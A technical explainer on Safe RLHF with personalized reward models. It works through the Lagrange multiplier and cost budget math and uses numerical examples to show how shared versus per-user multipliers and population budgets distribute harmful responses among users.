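# Shared and per-user Lagrange multipliers and cost budgets in personalized constrained RLHF

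## Safe RLHF and personal reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write responses that the second model scores highly. Constrained RLHF adds another model that scores how harmful each response is, and training must keep average harm below a chosen level while raising helpfulness. Personalized RLHF scores helpfulness separately for each user, because people want different things from the same assistant.

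A system that combines Safe RLHF with personal reward models has a different reward for each user but one measure of harm. Constrained RLHF weighs harm against helpfulness with a single number, the Lagrange multiplier, which rises when responses exceed a limit on harm, called the cost budget, and falls when they are below it. The cost budget is also a single number. Both come from a setting with one reward, and it is not obvious that all users should share either of them when each user has a different reward.

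### From comparisons to a reward

The raw material of RLHF is the comparison. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. A reward model turns a large collection of such choices into a function R(y, x) that gives any response a number. The usual link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons:

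P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ(R(y₁, x) − R(y₂, x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)) over the recorded comparisons, so a comparison adds a lot to the loss when the model scores the rejected response far above the chosen one.

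This formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted choice the same. A reward model can therefore rank responses, but its zero has no meaning, and no score marks where a response becomes good enough. This hardly matters for helpfulness, but a safety limit needs a fixed reference point.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

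Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, written π, to raise its expected reward. Without some restraint, this tends to go wrong because the reward model is accurate only for text similar to what people compared, and a long enough search will find strange text that scores well.

The standard restraint is a charge for moving away from the starting point. Training keeps a frozen copy of the original model, the reference model π_ref. Whenever the new model makes a piece of text more likely than the reference model did, the reward for that text falls by β times the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Averaged over the new model's responses, this charge equals β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The objective becomes:

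maximize E[R(y, x)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. With β at 0.1, the penalty for a response that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 units of reward.

### Separate labels for help and harm

A single comparison combines two questions, which response is more helpful and which is safer, and these can have opposite answers. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed, well-organized answer follows the instruction better, but a refusal is safer. Annotators who must choose the better response overall have to decide whether helpfulness or safety matters more, and they will not all decide the same way.

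The Peking University team therefore collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Crowdworkers first labelled each response safe or harmful, and a response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, which range from hate speech and financial crime to self-harm. They then ranked pairs of responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was modestly higher with separate judgements, at 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, than with one overall judgement, at 61.65%. Any cost model shared by all users depends on labels of this kind, and here the annotators disagreed about harm roughly a third of the time.

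The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and the safety labels together train the cost model C(y, x). Suppose y₁ is the more harmful of two responses, and let s be +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The loss for the pair is:

−log σ(C(y₁, x) − C(y₂, x)) − log σ(s₁·C(y₁, x)) − log σ(s₂·C(y₂, x))

The first term is again a Bradley-Terry loss, but it compares responses by harmfulness instead of preference. It orders the responses without setting the zero point of the cost scale. The two terms with labels set the zero point, because they shrink when harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs.

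Dai and colleagues justify those terms with an imaginary response y₀ that lies exactly on the border between safe and harmful and has a cost of 0. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability that y is more harmful than y₀ is σ(C(y, x) − 0). Labeling y "harmful" therefore amounts to judging it more harmful than y₀, and labeling it "safe" amounts to judging it less harmful. On this reading, a cost of +2 means an 88% chance that the response is harmful, and a cost of −2 means a 12% chance. The peer-reviewed version, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), states that unsafe responses have positive cost and all others have negative cost.

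Both kinds of data mattered. When the researchers replaced the cost model with the raw output of a plain safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. Without the safety labels, there is no threshold against which to adjust the multiplier, so the weight on harm stays fixed.

### A limit on average cost

As Dai and colleagues first write the problem, training should maximize expected reward subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt and every response the model can generate. Reinforcement learning works with samples and averages, and it has no straightforward way to guarantee something about every possible response. They therefore replace the rule with one about the expected cost, and add an adjustable offset d:

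maximize J_R(θ) = E[R(y, x)], subject to J_C(θ) = E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0

Here θ denotes the language model's parameters. Writing τ for −d turns the constraint into E[C(y, x)] ≤ τ, where τ is the cost budget. An offset of 3 gives a budget of −3, which is stricter than a budget of 0 because the average response must lie well inside the safe region. The original rule forbade every harmful response, but this constraint limits only the average cost, so some responses can still be harmful. The expectation is also taken over one common pool of prompts, and the formula does not include who sent each prompt.

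The Lagrangian method folds the constraint into the objective:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0, of [−J_R(θ) + λ·J_C(θ)]

If the model exceeds its budget, J_C is positive and raising λ increases the bracket without limit, so that model cannot be the minimum. If the model is below its budget, J_C is negative, so the bracket is largest at λ = 0 and only the reward remains. The constraint is then called slack, and its optimal multiplier is zero. When the budget binds, λ settles at a positive value, which in the standard theory is the amount of expected reward that one more unit of budget would add.

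For a given λ, the language model trains on R − λC together with a KL penalty. In their implementation, Dai and colleagues divide the loss by 1 + λ and split the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost. Setting aside the details of the learning algorithm, the resulting objective is (R − λC) / (1 + λ), minus a KL penalty of constant strength β/2. Multiplying this objective by 1 + λ gives R − λC with a KL penalty of strength (1 + λ)·β/2, so the pull towards the reference model grows with λ. A λ from their experiments is therefore not quite the same quantity as a λ from a derivation in which β stays fixed.

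### How the multiplier moves

Training alternates between two updates. The language model takes a step with λ held still, and then λ takes a step according to the current cost:

ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α·λₖ·J_C(θₖ)

The learning rate α controls how fast λ changes. Suppose λ is 1, α is 0.04 and average cost exceeds the budget by 2. The logarithm of λ then rises by 0.08, so λ becomes 1.083. If average cost were instead 2 below the budget, λ would fall to 0.923.

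Because the update acts on the logarithm, λ can approach zero but always stays positive. The factor λₖ on the right comes from differentiating with respect to ln λ, and it makes the multiplier move faster when it is large. From λ = 0.1, with the same excess cost of 2, one step raises the multiplier only to 0.1008, about a hundredth of the increase from a starting value ten times as large. A multiplier that has fallen very low therefore recovers slowly when harm returns.

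Dai and colleagues estimate J_C with a moving average of the cost model's recent scores, because J_C is an expectation over all prompts and responses and can't be computed exactly. The average smooths out the noise of individual batches but adds some delay. It also pools scores from all recent responses, so a run of harmful responses to one sort of prompt raises it only slightly. Their training curve for the first round plots λ alongside this average over about 300 steps. They use it to illustrate how λ shrinks once the model satisfies the constraint, which keeps training from pushing harmlessness further than the budget requires.

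### Three rounds of training

The experiments began with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. It was suitable partly because it gave harmful and harmless responses about equally often. In each round, the researchers sampled responses, collected labels, trained a new reward model and cost model, and ran the constrained training. Before the second and third rounds, they also attacked the current model with hostile prompts (red-teaming) and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. The reference model also changed, and in the second round it was the model produced by the first.

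| Round | Resulting model | Budget (τ) | Starting λ | Learning rate of λ (α) | KL coefficient (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beaver-v1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2 | Beaver-v2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Beaver-v3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.1 |

The researchers set all of these values by hand. After the first round, they made the budget much stricter and quadrupled the multiplier's learning rate. Under the Bradley-Terry interpretation of the cost model, a single response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of being harmful.

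Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, against 2.45% for Beaver-v3. On the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses in paired comparisons into ratings, human evaluators put Beaver-v3 about 364 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points above it for harmlessness. These gains come from the whole procedure, including new labels and red-teaming, so they give little evidence of what the multiplier contributed. The researchers also used their own evaluation prompts.

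A comparison with fixed weights tests the multiplier more directly. The team trained models on R − ν·C with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100, and had GPT-4 judge each against Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 and below, and of 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided these extremes but still did worse than Safe RLHF on the two qualities combined.

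This is decent evidence that searching for the weight automatically works better than guessing it. It is weaker evidence that changing λ during training is valuable in itself, since in the ideal version of the problem λ settles at a constant, and a weight fixed at that constant should lead to the same model. The seven fixed values are far enough apart that the right one could lie between them. If an adaptive multiplier helps because it finds the right value, and the right value differs from user to user, the case for separate multipliers is much stronger.

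The constraint's effectiveness also depends on how well the cost model recognizes harm. For evaluation, Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on balanced data from all three rounds. It put 85.83% of test responses on the correct side of zero and ranked 70.44% of pairs correctly. Because the constraint applies to the cost model's scores, any errors in how it scores a kind of response carry over to the constraint for every user.

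These results come from a small 2023 model in single-turn conversations, and the percentages do not show how current models behave. The objective and the update rule, however, do not depend on model size.

### A reward model for each user

Safe RLHF pools the judgements of 70 annotators into one reward model. The peer-reviewed version by Dai and colleagues shows between 30,000 and 34,000 labelled pairs in each round, far more than one user of an assistant will ever supply. A full reward model fitted to a dozen comparisons would memorize them. Methods for personal reward models therefore share most of the model among users and fit only a small part to each user's own data.

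Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, fit personal reward models with low-rank adapters. An adapter leaves a trained network's weight matrix unchanged and adds a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. In their method, the correction for user i is B·Wᵢ, where B is a d₁ × k matrix shared by all users and Wᵢ is a k × d₂ matrix specific to user i. Training fits B and all the Wᵢ together by maximum likelihood on all users' comparisons. If d₁ and d₂ are both 4,096 and k is 8, Wᵢ has 32,768 entries, compared with about 16.8 million in a full personal matrix.

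In their theory, the number of comparisons a full personal model needs from each user is proportional to d₁·d₂, ignoring logarithmic factors. With the shared matrix B and N users, this falls to d₁·k/N + d₂·k. The first term, for learning B, shrinks as more users join, but the second, for learning the personal part Wᵢ, does not. The tradeoff is an error that depends on how much of the variation between users lies outside the k shared directions. B may therefore serve a user with very unusual tastes poorly, whatever their Wᵢ.

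Liu and colleagues tested their method on the five most active labellers in a dataset of Reddit summaries, with 5,373 comparisons for each, so the experiment did not test scarce data. On Llama-3 8B, the method predicted 74.65% of choices correctly, against 73.25% for an earlier approach that shares a representation among users.

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, come closer to realistic amounts of data. In their method, Meta Reward Modeling, a user's reward is a weighted sum of a few base reward functions that everyone shares:

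Rᵤ(y, x) = w₁·φ₁(y, x) + … + w_K·φ_K(y, x)

Only the weights differ between users, and the experiments use two base functions, so two numbers describe each user. The method is named after meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new tasks; here each user is a task. Training splits each user's comparisons into a smaller and a larger part. It adjusts the weights on the smaller part, beginning from a starting point shared by all users, then tests them on the larger part and uses the errors to improve both the starting point and the base functions. Users whose preferences the adapted model still predicts badly count for more in this update. For a new user, one or a few gradient steps from the learned starting point produce the weights.

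Meta Reward Modeling predicts people's choices only slightly better than a single reward model for everyone. In the PRISM dataset, 1,287 people gave feedback on responses in an average of six conversations each. The single model predicted 64.4% of their choices, while Meta Reward Modeling predicted 64.9% using the same underlying text representation and 65.3% using a newer one. None of the rival personal methods beat the single model on PRISM. On the Reddit data, with 100 comparisons from each training user and 50 from each new user, the single model predicted 67.8% of choices, and Meta Reward Modeling predicted 68.8% with the same representation and 69.6% with the newer one.

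Average accuracy also hides large differences between users. For the tenth of PRISM users whom Meta Reward Modeling served worst, accuracy was about 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this shortfall must be due to chance, because each user supplied few test comparisons and the worst tenth was identified from the test results themselves. Still, a personal multiplier, or any other quantity calculated from one user's reward model, would depend on a fairly unreliable estimate of what that user wants.

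Neither method contains a cost model. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not explicitly enforce safety constraints, and they see a tension between individual preferences and the limits that a society shares. They suggest building global constraints into the meta-training, or combining personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs, but they did not try either. In their experiments, they only predict preferences and do not train a language model on the personal rewards.

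The shared safety model in that proposal could be the cost model C of Safe RLHF. For user u, the reward Rᵤ replaces R, so the training signal becomes Rᵤ − λC, while C and the limit τ on expected cost stay the same. Safe RLHF uses one λ and one budget τ for all users, which leaves open whether either should also be set per user. No published experiment appears to compare per-user multipliers with a shared one, so the choice has to rest largely on derivations and on results from related problems.

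## How a user's reward changes the multiplier

The multiplier that meets a given budget depends on the reward, so it changes when a personal reward model replaces the common one. An exact formula for the best policy shows by how much. A policy gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, so a language model is a policy. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) derive the formula for a constrained problem with one reward in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They use it to choose among a language model's responses without changing the model's weights, but the formula also describes the ideal result of training.

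### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

Write r and c for the reward and cost of a response. The constrained problem, with the KL penalty included, is:

maximize E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to E[c] ≤ τ

With λ held fixed, the Lagrangian method turns this into a problem without a constraint:

maximize E[r − λc] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λτ

The term λτ does not depend on the policy. The rest splits into a separate problem for each prompt, because the probabilities chosen for one prompt place no limit on those for another. For a single prompt, let p(y) be the probability of response y under the reference model and q(y) its probability under some candidate policy. The candidate's score is:

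F(q) = Σ q(y)·(r − λc) − β·Σ q(y)·ln(q(y) / p(y))

Now take the reference model and reweight each response by the exponential of its net reward:

π_λ(y) = p(y)·exp((r − λc)/β) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ p(y)·exp((r − λc)/β)

Dividing by Z(λ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r − λc = β·ln(π_λ(y)/p(y)) + β·ln Z(λ). Substituting this into F(q) leaves:

F(q) = β·ln Z(λ) − β·KL(q ‖ π_λ)

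A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best candidate is therefore π_λ, with a score of β·ln Z(λ).

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and Z(λ) by the same factor, which cancels. The policy therefore depends only on differences in reward between responses, as Bradley-Terry predictions do.

### From the policy to the multiplier

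Averaging the best score over prompts and putting λτ back gives the dual function:

D(λ) = β·Eₓ[ln Z(λ)] + λτ

The optimal multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that makes D smallest. A search over all possible policies has become a search over one number, and the derivatives of D show where that number lies. Differentiating Z(λ) multiplies each term by −c/β, and dividing by Z(λ) turns the weights back into the probabilities of π_λ. The result is an expected cost:

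D′(λ) = τ − E[c], with the expectation taken under π_λ

Differentiating again gives a variance:

D″(λ) = (1/β)·Eₓ[Var(c)], with the variance taken among responses to the same prompt under π_λ

Since τ is constant, the slope of expected cost in λ is −D″(λ), which is never positive. Raising the multiplier therefore never raises expected cost, and leaves it unchanged only if, for each prompt, every response the policy might give has the same cost.

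If the policy already meets the budget at λ = 0, D rises from the start and the optimal multiplier is zero. Otherwise D falls until D′(λ) = 0, where it reaches its minimum and expected cost equals τ.

These results require three conditions. Rewards and costs must be bounded. Some policy must have an expected cost strictly below the budget, because otherwise there may be no finite λ that produces the best allowed policy. The policy must also be able to assign any probabilities to responses. A real network can only produce the probabilities its parameters allow, so training reaches these solutions approximately at best.

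Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, prove the same result for several constraints at once, with a multiplier for each. To check whether the conditions are realistic, they sampled 128 responses from the reproduced Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the cost model from the first round of Safe RLHF. The costs appeared to be bounded, and the dual function curved upwards around a clear minimum.

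A personal reward does not affect the second condition. Whether some policy can meet the budget depends on the cost model, the prompts and the reference model, none of which contains the reward. If two users send the same prompts, the same budgets are achievable for both, however much their rewards differ.

### The multiplier as a price

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible responses, and the reference model gives each half the time. The harmful response has a cost of +1 and the harmless one a cost of −1. Let β be 1 and the budget τ be −0.8. If h is the share of harmful responses, the expected cost is h − (1 − h) = 2h − 1, so the budget allows at most 10% of responses to be harmful.

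The reward gap g is the reward of the harmful response minus that of the harmless one. The formula for π_λ then gives the odds of a harmful response:

h / (1 − h) = exp(g − 2λ)

The penalty counts twice because the two costs differ by 2. At the budget the odds are 1 to 9, so g − 2λ = −ln 9, and therefore:

λ = (g + ln 9) / 2

For a user with a gap of 2, this gives λ = 2.10. Loosening the budget from −0.8 to −0.7 raises the permitted share of harmful responses from 10% to 15%. The user's expected reward rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and the KL penalty falls from 0.368 to 0.270 because the policy can move back towards the reference model. The total gain is 0.198 for a budget change of 0.1, or 1.98 per unit, which lies between the multipliers at the old budget (2.10) and the new one (1.87).

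In general, λ is the rate at which the best attainable value of the objective rises as the budget loosens. Changing τ directly changes D at a rate of λ per unit, and the resulting small shift in the optimal λ has no first-order effect because D is flat at its minimum. Chittepu and colleagues call λ a shadow price for harmfulness, the economist's term for the marginal value of a limited resource. It reflects reductions in the KL penalty as well as gains in reward. In the example, even a user with a gap of zero, who doesn't care which response comes back, has a multiplier of 1.10, entirely because the reference model is harmful half the time and moving away from it incurs a KL penalty.

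The multiplier also depends on how tight the budget is. Chittepu and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B by generating 20 responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest r − λc. With no penalty, the average cost was −3.50, so budgets of −2 and −3 were slack and had a multiplier of zero. The multiplier was 0.61 for a budget of −4, 1.66 for −4.25 and 17.37 for −4.5, while no multiplier could meet a budget of −5. The reward model was the same throughout. Each multiplier therefore applies to one budget and one set of available responses, and isn't a general measure of how much this reward conflicts with safety.

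When GPT-4o-mini rated the selected responses in Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, its harmlessness scores hardly changed as λ rose from 0 to 0.6 and then to 2. They attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate reward and cost models they used for evaluation. That explanation is reasonable, but the derivation guarantees only that a higher λ never raises the cost model's own average score, not that a person would notice the difference.

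### Three users with the same budget

A common reward model tends to cancel out opposite tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers formal responses and another who prefers casual ones, for whom a pooled model scores the two styles about equally. Personal rewards keep both preferences. For user u, the best policy becomes:

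π_{u,λ}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp((Rᵤ − λC)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its total. The derivation does not require a single reward, so each user has a dual function Dᵤ(λ), which is minimized at that user's multiplier, λᵤ. This assumes that the language model's response distribution can depend on the user, for example through a profile in its input. If the distribution is the same for everyone, there is only one policy, and separate multipliers would act as different weights in a single combined objective.

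Suppose three users have reward gaps of 0, 2 and 6 in the two-response example, and each has an individual budget of −0.8.

| Reward gap (g) | Harmful responses with no penalty | λ that meets the budget | Harmful responses at λ = 2.10 | Expected cost at λ = 2.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.10 | 1.5% | −0.97 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.10 | 10% | −0.80 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 4.10 | 86% | +0.72 |

The multiplier of 2.10 meets the budget exactly for the user in the middle. It makes the model much safer than the budget requires for the user with no preference, and it barely restrains the model for the user with a gap of 6. For that user, 98% of responses are harmful at a λ of 1, half at 3, and 12% at 4. The second derivative explains this pattern. When nearly all responses are harmful, cost varies little between responses, so a small increase in the penalty has almost no effect.

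Huang and colleagues note that maximizing with an arbitrary fixed λ does not necessarily solve the constrained problem. In the table, a λ of 2.10 solves a constrained problem for every user, but with the budget in the last column instead of −0.8. Sharing the multiplier therefore results in individual budgets that nobody chose, and the user whose reward most favors the harmful response gets the loosest one.

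A developer could instead give everyone the highest multiplier that any user needs. At λ = 4.10, all three users meet the budget, with harmful rates of 0.03%, 0.2% and 10%. But λ penalizes every response with a positive cost, including responses that the cost model scores wrongly or gives only a small cost. The first two users would lose borderline but useful answers because of the third user's tastes, and one new user with a larger gap would raise the penalty for everyone again.

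The constraint has no effect on users who prefer the harmless response by more than ln 9, or about 2.20. For them, the formula gives a negative number, so the multiplier is zero. With a gap of −4, for example, only 1.8% of responses are harmful even without a penalty.

These figures are for a fixed KL penalty. In Safe RLHF's training, the effective KL penalty grows with λ. Applying that rule to the example, with β still at 1, gives multipliers of 1.22, 3.44 and 7.88. The multipliers differ more between users, but their order is the same.

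### Why multipliers are not comparable between users

The table does not rank users by how much they want harmful responses, because λ is measured in units of reward per unit of cost, and the unit of reward differs between users. All users share one cost model, and its safety labels fix its zero point, but each user's reward comes from that user's own comparisons and has its own unit.

The unit depends partly on how consistently a person chooses. Suppose two users both prefer the harmful response by 2 units on some true scale, but one is three times as consistent as the other. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model as the special case in which the noise in people's judgements has a scale of exactly 1. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no separate parameter for a user's noise, so greater consistency shows up as a larger reward gap. The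 less consistent user picks the harmful response 88% of the time and gets a gap of 2, while the other picks it 99.8% of the time and gets a gap of 6. Under the common budget, their multipliers are 2.10 and 4.10, even though their preferences are equally strong.

The comparisons cannot separate these two explanations. In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), the log-odds of a choice are a weighted difference in rewards divided by a temperature, which represents noise. Doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves every predicted choice the same. The method removes this ambiguity by making each user's weights add up to 1. This convention gives a definite answer for prediction, but it does not reveal whether a user with a low temperature cares more or merely answers more consistently.

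*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that infers a short numerical description of a user from a few comparisons and feeds it to a common reward model. The learned rewards differed vastly in scale from one description to another, and the researchers concluded that they could not compare these rewards directly. Their numerical example is less helpful because it contrasts rewards of 100 and 50 with rewards of 50 and 0. The difference is 50 in both cases, so only the zero point changes. That affects neither the policy nor the multiplier λ, which depends on the size of the difference.

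Regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its data too closely, also affects the scale. If a user picks the harmful response every time, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes this excessive growth of score margins as predicted probabilities approach 1, and adds a penalty that keeps the best solution finite. Dai and colleagues use a simpler penalty, proportional to the square of each reward. They set its strength to 0 in the first round of Safe RLHF and to 0.01 in the second and third.

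The strength of the penalty used to fit the rewards can have a large effect on a user's multiplier. If a user always picks the harmful one of two responses, and the two rewards are fitted with a squared penalty averaged over both, a strength of 0.1 gives a fitted gap of 2.1, and the multiplier that meets the budget is 2.16. With the same answers, Dai and colleagues' value of 0.01 gives a gap of 3.9 and a multiplier of 3.06, and 0.001 gives 5.8 and 4.02. An engineer who changed the strength to make the reward model more accurate would also change every user's multiplier, perhaps without noticing.

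Personal reward models are especially vulnerable to this. A user who has supplied six comparisons may well have answered all six the same way, in which case the regularization or the number of gradient steps largely determines the size of the gap.

### Whether normalizing the rewards would help

One obvious fix is to put all rewards on one scale before applying the shared multiplier. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to do this by modifying GRPO, a common training algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and scores each by how many standard deviations its reward lies above the batch average. The personalized version instead uses the mean and standard deviation of all past rewards for the user's preference group, so it compares each response with what is normal for that group.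 *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) describes a related problem with GRPO, in which pooled statistics give an individual user both the wrong baseline and the wrong scale.

The method improved personalization modestly. With it, a model correctly picked a person's next film from four candidates 65.77% of the time, compared with 63.79% with ordinary GRPO. The experiments covered film recommendations, reviews and descriptions of music. They had no cost model, so they do not show how normalization affects a safety constraint, but that can be worked out from the formula for the best policy.

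Subtracting a user's mean reward does not change the optimal policy, because a constant cancels, but dividing by the standard deviation does. If one user's rewards are three times as large as another's on every prompt, this division removes the difference, and one λ then works for both. A common multiplier would be much easier to defend if most of the variation between users came from consistency or regularization.

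But users also differ in what they want. Suppose the three example users' rewards all have a standard deviation of 2 across their prompts. Dividing the rewards by 2 turns the gaps of 0, 2 and 6 into 0, 1 and 3. The multipliers that meet the budget are now 1.10, 1.60 and 2.60, and giving everyone 1.60 produces harmful rates of 3.9%, 10% and 45%. Part of the improvement comes only from shrinking all rewards relative to β, which keeps the model closer to its starting point and so makes it less personalized on harmless prompts too.

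Normalizing rewards within each prompt goes further and removes all information about how strongly a user prefers one response. With equal numbers of the two responses in a batch, dividing by the standard deviation makes the reward gap exactly 2 for any user who prefers the harmful response and −2 for any user who prefers the harmless one. The two groups still need different multipliers, 2.10 and 0.10 respectively.

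Poddar and colleagues replace each reward with the probability that the user would prefer the response to others in the data. These scores lie between 0 and 1 for every user, and in simulated robot tasks they led to better policies than raw rewards. In the two-response example, the gap would be at most 1 in either direction, and the multipliers for a budget of −0.8 would fall between 0.60 and 1.60. This range is narrower, but the right multiplier still depends on which response the user prefers and how reliably they prefer it.

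Normalization is therefore worth doing, since it removes differences that come only from how the reward models were fitted. But one multiplier would meet the same budget for everyone only if users had the same reward gaps wherever safety is at stake, and personal reward models are used because people's rewards differ.

### A common price or a common amount

With a shared λ, every user's policy gives up the same number of reward units to avoid one unit of cost, and the amount of harm that remains depends on the user's reward. A shared individual budget instead fixes the amount of harm for each user and lets the rate at which reward is traded for cost vary. Similarly, governments can tax each tonne of pollution or cap the number of tonnes.

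The usual argument for a shared multiplier is efficiency. If only the total amount of harm matters, as under a budget on the average over all users, then harm should be reduced where that loses the least reward, and a shared multiplier achieves this. The argument depends on a unit of reward being worth the same to everyone. This is a rough approximation for money and hardly even that for learned rewards, because their unit depends on how consistently a person answered and how strongly an engineer regularized the model.

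The same cost model produces a cost of −0.8 for any user, so a limit on cost means the same thing for every user, unlike a limit on the multiplier. If the aim is to cap the harm any user receives, users should share a budget, and each user's multiplier has to be determined from that user's reward.

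## One cost budget for the whole population

A cost budget can apply to each user's responses separately or to the average over all users. Safe RLHF limits an average, because its expected cost runs over one common pool of prompts. The simplest way to personalize it is to keep that limit and give each user their own reward, which results in a population budget. To write it down, give each user u a weight wᵤ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let Eᵤ stand for the average over that user's prompts and the responses they receive:

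Σᵤ wᵤ·Eᵤ[C(y, x)] ≤ τ

### One constraint, one multiplier

Users with their own rewards and their own policies might seem to need their own multipliers, but under a population budget they need only one. If the objective uses the same weights as the constraint, training should:

maximize Σᵤ wᵤ·(Eᵤ[Rᵤ] − β·KLᵤ), subject to Σᵤ wᵤ·Eᵤ[C] ≤ τ

Here KLᵤ is the divergence of user u's policy from the reference model. The Lagrangian method turns this into:

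maximize Σᵤ wᵤ·(Eᵤ[Rᵤ − λC] − β·KLᵤ) + λτ

Each term of the sum contains only one user's policy, so for a fixed λ the problem splits into a separate problem for each user, whose solution is the policy π_{u,λ} from the previous section. The weight wᵤ multiplies a user's whole term, so it does not affect which policy is best for that user. Only λ connects the users. The slope of the dual function is τ minus the weighted average cost, and the optimal λ is the one value that brings this average down to τ, or zero if the average is already at or below τ when λ is zero.

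Different multipliers would waste part of the budget. A user's multiplier is the rate at which their best attainable objective rises as their permitted cost rises. If two users with equal weights had multipliers of 1 and 4, moving a little permitted cost from the first to the second would lower the first user's objective by 1 per unit and raise the second's by 4, while the average cost stayed the same.

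The number of multipliers depends on the number of constraints, not on the number of rewards or policies. A developer who wants one budget for the whole population should use a shared multiplier. Setting a different multiplier for each user in effect gives each user a different budget.

### Who uses up the budget

The three users from the previous section had reward gaps of 0, 2 and 6. If they share a population budget of −0.8 with equal weights, up to 10% of all their responses may be harmful, and the multiplier that meets this budget is about 3.44. The table compares the result with individual budgets of −0.8, and its last column shows how each user's expected reward minus KL penalty changes.

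| Reward gap (g) | λ with an individual budget | Harmful responses | λ with the population budget | Harmful responses | Change in reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 10% | 3.44 | 0.1% | −0.32 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 10% | 3.44 | 0.7% | −0.47 |
| 6 | 4.10 | 10% | 3.44 | 29% | +1.43 |

On average, 10% of responses are harmful either way, but under the population budget nearly all of them go to the third user. The first user is worse off despite having no preference between the responses, because the larger multiplier pushes their policy further from the reference model.

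The outcome for one user also depends on who else is in the population. Take the user with a gap of 6 and add users with a gap of 0, keeping the average at 10%:

| Users with a gap of 0 | λ | Harmful responses, gap of 0 | Harmful responses, gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.10 | – | 10% |
| 1 | 3.70 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 3.02 | 0.2% | 49% |
| 9 | 2.08 | 1.5% | 86% |
| 19 | 1.42 | 5.5% | 96% |

Each new user needs only a small multiplier to stay within 10%, so the average harm rate falls when they join. The shared multiplier then falls until the average is back at the budget, and most of the extra harm goes to the user who wants it. Adding harmless users therefore loosens the constraint on the eager user, even though that user's prompts and preferences have not changed. With enough harmless users, the eager user's harm rate approaches 98%.

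These figures come from the two-response formula, and no experiment has measured the effect. Real users send many kinds of prompts, and a real model can't adapt to each of them perfectly.

### Counting users or counting messages

The average depends on how users are weighted. Safe RLHF averages over a common pool of prompts, which counts messages, so a person who writes a hundred times a day has a hundred times the weight of a person who writes once. This constrains responses to heavy users more tightly than responses to occasional ones. If the user with a gap of 6 sends half of the three users' messages and the other two split the rest, the multiplier is 3.70 and that user's harmful rate is 20%. If the same user sends only one message in twenty, the multiplier is 2.08 and the rate is 86%.

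Weighting users equally removes this difference but allows more total harm. When the eager user sends half the messages, the multiplier stays at 3.44 and about 15% of all messages get a harmful response. Weighting messages equally makes more sense for harm to other people, which depends on how many harmful responses the model produces. Weighting users equally fits better when the concern is what a typical person receives.

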